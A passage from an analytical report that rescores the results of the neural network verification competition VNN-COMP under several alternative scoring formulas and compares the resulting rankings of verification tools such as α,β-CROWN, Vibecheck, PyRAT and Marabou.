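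α,β-CROWN's error reduced its lead over Vibecheck considerably. With "unknown" instead of the wrong answer, it would have led by 92 points rather than 65, partly because its higher total would have lowered Vibecheck's percentage on SoundnessBench from 100 to 89.8. If three of its correct answers there had also been wrong, Vibecheck would have won the competition (own arithmetic).

The organisers do not yet use the known answers for scoring, so a false proof on SoundnessBench still earns 10 points if no tool submits an exact counterexample. In 2026 this probably made little difference, because α,β-CROWN found almost all the hidden counterexamples. The tools other than α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found at most 34 of the presumed 46, so without those two, false proofs on at least 12 instances would have counted as correct.

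The existing benchmarks with known answers, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, would not have resolved the doubts about ACT's proofs on ViT. SoundnessBench uses only simple layers and SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, so a verifier can handle both correctly and still make errors on transformers. ACT also did not enter SoundnessBench. The α,β-CROWN team refers to earlier research on hidden counterexamples that also covers vision transformers, so a version of ViT with known answers seems feasible. The organisers could then treat the hidden counterexamples as the answers of an additional tool, provided they pass the same exact check as every other tool's counterexamples.

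## The final rankings under other formulas

The rescorings so far changed the penalty or removed the time bonus, but kept the division by the best total, the floor at zero and the sum of percentages. The organisers could reasonably have chosen differently for any of these. The comparison below applies five alternative formulas to the published results, keeping the tools' answers fixed. All rescored figures were calculated for this report from the organisers' tables.

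The comparison covers 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2026 in full. For 2024 it includes only the two formulas that can be calculated from each tool's regular-track totals alone, and it leaves out 2025. The reference ranking for 2021 is the one with multiple overheads, which has ERAN third and oval fourth and includes the random baseline randgen.

### Five alternatives

The simplest alternative is to count solved instances. If tool $t$ proved $u_{t,b}$ instances of benchmark $b$ and falsified $f_{t,b}$, its result is

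$$C_t = \sum_b (u_{t,b} + f_{t,b}).$$

This count suits a reader who wants to know how many instances a tool solved in total. Benchmarks with many instances dominate it, and wrong answers carry no penalty.

Someone with one particular kind of network may care more about how well a tool does on the problems it can handle. The mean benchmark score measures this. It divides the overall score $S_t$ by the number $n_t$ of benchmarks the tool entered, so a tool loses nothing by skipping one:

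$$M_t = \frac{S_t}{n_t}.$$

A sum of ranks uses only the order of the tools on each benchmark. The best tool gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Tied tools share the average of their places, and all tools without a positive total share the last places. The tool with the lowest sum wins. With this formula, an exceptional result by one tool cannot lower the other tools' percentages, but a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one.

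The fourth alternative removes the floor at zero, so that a tool pays in full for its errors:

$$S'_t = \sum_b 100 \cdot \frac{P_{t,b}}{\max_u P_{u,b}}.$$

The fifth takes its point values from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify ordinary software. SV-COMP awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation. It deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. The double reward makes sense for neural networks too, since a proof must cover every permitted input while one bad input is enough to falsify a property. With $e_{t,b}$ for the number of penalised answers, the points on a benchmark become

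$$P_{t,b} = 2u_{t,b} + f_{t,b} - k\,e_{t,b}, \qquad k = 16 \text{ or } 32.$$

The rescoring keeps the floor and the division by the best total. The benchmark tables do not separate wrong proofs from false alarms, so one run of the rescoring deducts 16 points for every error and another deducts 32.

The main change under SV-COMP's point values is that a proof earns twice as many points as a counterexample. The accuracy a tool needs for guessing to raise its score on average hardly changes. It must be right more than 32/34 of the time when it reports a possible proof, and more than 16/17 of the time when it reports a possible violation. Both thresholds are 94.1%, compared with 93.75% under VNN-COMP's current penalty.

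### How much of the order survives

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of tools and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. The 13 tools of 2026 form 78 pairs. Ranking the tools by number of solved instances reverses three pairs, so tau is (75 − 3)/78, or 0.92.

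The next table shows the number of reversed pairs, with tau in brackets.

| Edition | Pairs | Instances solved | Mean benchmark score | Sum of ranks | No floor | Double points for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 0 (1.00) | 9 (0.77) | 6 (0.85) | 11 (0.72) | 1 (0.97) if errors cost 16; 3 (0.92) if 32 |
| 2022 | 55 | 4 (0.85) | 13 (0.53) | 0 (1.00) | 6 (0.78) | 2 (0.93) |
| 2023 | 21 | 1 (0.90) | 11 (−0.05) | 3 and one tie (0.67) | 4 (0.62) | 1 (0.90) |
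| 2024 | 28 | 3 (0.79) | 4 (0.71) | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 78 | 3 (0.92) | 11 (0.72) | 3 (0.92) | 2 (0.95) | 1 (0.97) |

The full order stays the same in only two of these 22 cases, the count of solved instances in 2021 and the sum of ranks in 2022. A swap between ninth and tenth place changes tau as much as a swap between first and second, so the leading places need a separate table.

| Edition | Published top three | Instances solved | Mean benchmark score | Sum of ranks | No floor | Double points for proofs |
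|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, ERAN | same | α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, oval | same | same | same |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet | same | FastBATLLNN, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB | same | same | same |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT | FastBATLLNN, α,β-CROWN, nnenum | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT | same | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NeVer2 | – | – | – |
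| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | same | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright | same | same | same |

α,β-CROWN wins in 20 of the 22 cases. It loses first place only by the mean benchmark score, in 2022 and 2023, both times to FastBATLLNN, which entered a single benchmark.

In 2023 the scores behind the winner were close, with Marabou at 594.1 points, PyRAT at 585.5 and NeuralSAT at 547.0. Marabou's second place depended on full marks for 200 proofs on ViT, where its competition version later turned out to be unsound. Without those proofs, Marabou would have had 494.1 points and come fourth, so correcting one benchmark changes the top three as much as most of the alternative formulas do.

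In the 2024 count of solved instances, nnenum overtakes Marabou by only four, with 1,398 to Marabou's 1,394. Marabou would have stayed ahead if the organisers had accepted five of its 402 penalised answers on safeNLP.

Ranking the 2021 tools by solved instances gives the published order only if the count excludes the unscored cifar2020 benchmark. Bak and colleagues include that benchmark in their totals, where nnenum has 310 solved instances. That total would move nnenum from eighth place to sixth, past Debona and Venus.

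For 2026 the individual results are as follows. The last column charges 16 points per error.

| Tool | Published score | Instances solved | Mean benchmark score | Sum of ranks | No floor | Double points for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 97.7 | 45.5 | 2344.0 | 2346.3 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 94.9 | 56.5 | 2278.6 | 2276.7 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 75.6 | 96.0 | 1813.6 | 1797.3 |
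| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 78.4 | 111.0 | 1519.7 | 1716.0 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 60.5 | 171.5 | 1149.5 | 1086.2 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 81.2 | 191.5 | 1055.5 | 1074.5 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 91.0 | 181.5 | 1000.5 | 985.0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 49.2 | 184.5 | 984.5 | 873.5 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 41.6 | 202.5 | 520.3 | 607.3 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 59.1 | 216.5 | 594.7 | 639.9 |
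| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 40.8 | 230.0 | 389.3 | 507.2 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 41.0 | 228.5 | 395.8 | 391.3 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 268.5 | −6935.0 | 0 |

Ranking the tools by the number of instances solved puts Bright above NNV and CORA, and ACT above SuperSimple. ACT leads SuperSimple by seven instances, and its total includes the 200 doubtful proofs on ViT. This ranking also depends heavily on safeNLP, which has 1,080 of the regular track's 3,373 instances (32%) but contributes only one twenty-fourth of the maximum score.

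### Coverage and quality

A tool's overall score is its mean benchmark score multiplied by the number of benchmarks it entered. In 2026 Bright, from the University of Kent, entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and averaged 91.0 points. PyRAT entered all 24 and averaged 75.6. PyRAT placed third and Bright seventh in the published ranking. Ranking by mean score would move Bright up to third and PyRAT down to sixth, behind CORA and NeuralSAT as well.

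On the 11 benchmarks that both tools entered, Bright has 1000.5 points and PyRAT has 995.4. PyRAT's average there is 90.5, half a point below Bright's. The 15-point gap between their overall averages doesn't show that Bright is the stronger verifier, because those averages cover different sets of benchmarks, and the 13 that Bright skipped include several on which most tools scored badly.

NNV came fifth, two places above Bright, because it earned 338.8 points on eight benchmarks that Bright skipped. On the 11 benchmarks that both tools entered, NNV scored 810.7 points, fewer than Bright. A user whose networks resemble those in the shared benchmarks would do better with Bright.

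A tool can also raise its mean by skipping hard benchmarks. PyRAT solved eight instances of lsnc-relu and one traffic sign instance, scoring 10.0 and 2.8 points respectively. NeuralSAT has no results on either benchmark. If PyRAT had skipped them too, its mean would have risen from 75.6 to 81.9, enough to pass both NeuralSAT (78.4) and CORA (81.2).

Ranking tools by their mean score over the benchmarks they entered favors FastBATLLNN most. In 2022 it entered only tllverifybench and solved all 32 instances. Three general verifiers also solved all 32, and FastBATLLNN scored higher only because it was faster. Its mean of 100.0 beats the 98.1 of α,β-CROWN, which entered 13 benchmarks. In 2023 the two tools tied on tllverifybench, and FastBATLLNN again comes first with a perfect mean. α,β-CROWN would return to first place in both years if the ranking included only tools that entered at least half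 of the benchmarks.

Even with such a rule, a ranking by mean score would differ greatly from the 2023 ranking. nnenum had the higher mean that year (73.7 to Marabou's 66.0), and on the six benchmarks it entered, it scored 441.9 points to Marabou's 365.5. Marabou placed second overall because it also scored 228.6 points on three benchmarks that nnenum did not enter: ViT, one on distribution shifts and one on traffic signs.

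What counts as entering a benchmark is not always clear. Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. ACT's developers list 14 benchmarks, but ACT appears in the results of only 11. Dividing its score by 14 instead of 11 would lower its mean from 59.1 to 46.5 and drop it from eighth place to ninth, behind n2v. The 2026 report's participation table lists six tools with one more benchmark each than the individual results show, including a 25th for Vibecheck in a track of 24. Using those counts would put SobolBox ahead of SuperSimple and change no other place.

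The sum of ranks treats coverage more like the official score, because a tool that skips a benchmark shares the last places there. It reproduces the published order exactly in 2022, but is less suitable for the lower places in 2021, where it ranks randgen ahead of the verifiers NV.jl and RPM. randgen solved 31 instances and RPM 72, but all of RPM's were on ACAS Xu. randgen found one counterexample on marabou-cifar10 and came seventh on that benchmark, ahead of six tools with no points. That one instance was worth 3.5 ranks, more than the difference between eighth and eleventh place on ACAS Xu.

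### The floor at zero and Marabou's 26 errors

The floor mattered most to Marabou in 2021. On verivital, Marabou answered all 60 instances. The organisers accepted 34 answers and judged 26 incorrect, which gave

$$34 \times 10 - 26 \times 100 = -2260.$$

These were all of Marabou's errors that year. With the floor, they reduce its score by only the 48.3 points that its 34 correct answers would have earned. Without the floor, verivital counts as −321.0 and Marabou's overall score falls from 339.0 to 18.0.

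The next table shows the 2021 ranking with no floor, with a floor of −100 per benchmark, and with the later penalty of 150 points. The 2021 benchmark tables have no column for errors, but the number of errors can be calculated from each tool's points and answers.

| Tool | Published | No floor | Limit of −100 | Penalty of 150, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 779.7 | 779.7 | 779.7 |
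| VeriNet | 705.0 | 705.0 | 705.0 | 705.0 |
| ERAN | 643.4 | 643.4 | 643.4 | 643.4 |
| oval | 581.8 | 581.8 | 581.8 | 581.8 |
| Marabou | 339.0 | 18.0 | 239.0 | 339.0 |
| Debona | 201.9 | 119.7 | 119.7 | 187.0 |
| Venus | 189.2 | 189.2 | 189.2 | 183.5 |
| nnenum | 184.6 | 184.6 | 184.6 | 184.6 |
| NNV | 57.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 50.7 |
| NV.jl | 48.1 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| RPM | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
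| DNNF | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| randgen | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

For a tool with many errors on one benchmark, the floor matters far more than the size of the penalty. Without the floor, Marabou drops from fifth place to eleventh, behind the falsifier DNNF. The larger penalty does not affect Marabou, because its score on verivital already counts as zero. That penalty only swaps Venus and nnenum, because Venus made one error on nn4sys.

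Whether the floor is fair depends on what caused the errors. In 2022 it helped CGDTest, whose proofs were apparently guesses. Without the floor, CGDTest would have scored −150.8 instead of 408.4 and finished last instead of fifth, which few readers would think unfair.

In 2023, NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, all on the traffic sign benchmark. Its total there was −5,250 points and the best tool's was 420, so without the floor this benchmark would have counted as −1,250. NeuralSAT would have fallen from fourth place to last, although it solved 452 instances without an error on the other seven benchmarks it entered. It would have fallen so far because the best tool's total was small. The same 35 errors on ACAS Xu, where the best total was 1,860, would have lowered its score by less than a quarter as much.

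A limit of −100 would be a compromise, since a tool could then lose as much on a benchmark as it could gain. NeuralSAT would have kept fourth place in 2023 with 447.0 points, five more than nnenum, and Marabou would have kept fifth in 2021. CGDTest would still have fallen to ninth in 2022, with 98.6 points, because it had large negative totals on three benchmarks. This limit would penalize errors across several benchmarks much more than a bug that affects only one.

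The floor had little effect on the top of the 2026 ranking. Without it, NeuralSAT would lose 205.8 points, most of them for its eight errors on SoundnessBench, but would stay fourth. Lower down, ACT would pass SuperSimple and SobolBox would pass nnenum. Agate, already last, would score about −6,935.

### Double points for proofs

Doubling the value of proofs changes the rankings least. In 2026 it swaps only ACT and SuperSimple, whichever penalty applies. The effect is small because tools with many proofs also tend to have many counterexamples, and dividing by the best total removes most of the remaining effect. Among the top eight tools, n2v, a new Python verifier from Vanderbilt University, loses the most points. It had 632 proofs and 1,045 counterexamples, and it loses 111 points but stays in eighth place.

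In 2023 PyRAT passes Marabou, by 583.5 points to 561.7. In 2022 PeregriNN passes CGDTest, as it did when the bonus was removed or the penalty raised. One other pair also changes places that year. With a penalty of 16 points per error, VERAPAK passes FastBATLLNN, while with a penalty of 32 points, Marabou passes CGDTest instead.

Adding up the points over all instances in 2026, with 2 per proof, 1 per counterexample and no penalties, would put NeuralSAT in third place with 4,276, ahead of PyRAT with 4,265. But NeuralSAT had 94 penalised answers and PyRAT had none, so deducting even one point per error would put PyRAT back ahead. At SV-COMP's lower penalty of 16, NeuralSAT's sum falls to 2,772, behind Bright (3,074) and NNV (3,019).

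NeuralSAT does better in the version with separate benchmarks, because its 86 errors on safeNLP can then affect only its score on that benchmark. Its safeNLP total is −23 points even with a penalty of only 16 points per error, so it scores 0% there and stays fourth overall.

### When a third tool decides between two others

Each tool's points on a benchmark are divided by the best tool's points, so the order of two tools can depend on a third. Suppose X solves 60 instances of one benchmark and 50 of another, while Y solves 40 and 72. If they are the only entrants, X wins. If Z also enters and solves 100 instances of the first benchmark and none of the second, X's lead over Y on the first benchmark shrinks and Y wins.

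| Tool | Solved, first | Solved, second | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 50 | 100.0 + 69.4 = 169.4 | 60.0 + 69.4 = 129.4 |
| Y | 40 | 72 | 66.7 + 100.0 = 166.7 | 40.0 + 100.0 = 140.0 |
| Z | 100 | 0 | – | 100.0 + 0 = 100.0 |

Z comes last, but Y now wins, even though X and Y have given exactly the same answers as before. X's lead of 20 instances on the first benchmark was worth 33.3 points when X had the best result there, but it is worth only 20 points now that Z has the best result.

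In 2026, Bright came seventh with 1000.5 points and n2v eighth with 984.5. Without α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the best remaining tool would set the divisor on every benchmark, and n2v would lead Bright by 1064.3 to 1046.3. n2v gains more because it scored a few points on benchmarks where the two leaders were far ahead of the rest. For instance, its 14 counterexamples on SoundnessBench would be worth 66.7 points instead of 26.4.

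The same change would more than triple PyRAT's lead over NeuralSAT, from 88 points to 310. Much of the increase comes from the traffic sign benchmark, where PyRAT found one counterexample and α,β-CROWN found 36. PyRAT earned 2.8 points there because its score was relative to α,β-CROWN's, and it would earn 100 if its own result were the best on the benchmark.

Any score that measures tools against the best one depends on the other entrants. Dividing by the number of instances in the benchmark instead would remove this dependence and make results comparable between years as long as the benchmark stays the same. However, a benchmark that no tool handles well would then contribute little to anyone's score. A plain count of solved instances is also independent of other entrants, but a sum of ranks depends on them because a new tool can come between two others on some benchmarks and not on the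 rest.

### The limits of rescoring

All these comparisons assume that the tools would have given the same answers under any formula, but the teams had prepared for the announced one. Müller and colleagues note that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, and several tools used different settings for different benchmarks. A team that expected double points for proofs could have spent less of each time limit searching for counterexamples. With no floor, the Marabou team would have had good reason to test more on verivital or to skip it. Under a mean score, many teams would have entered fewer benchmarks. These comparisons therefore probably understate how much another rule would change the ranking.

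The scoring rules also affect which benchmarks are chosen, because the teams propose and vote on the benchmarks. If large benchmarks carried more weight, a team would have a reason to propose large ones that suit its own tool.

Some alternative formulas need data that the benchmark tables do not contain. Since the organisers dropped the time bonus, the column for fastest answers has shown zero for every tool. Restoring the bonus for 2026 would require each tool's run-time on each instance and its start-up time. The 2021 tables count fastest answers but not second-fastest ones.

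Among the organisers' alternative rankings, only the one made after the 2024 tool updates moved any tool by more than one place. NeuralSAT rose to second in that ranking, but it stays last under both formulas computed here for 2024 because they use the tools' answers from before the updates.
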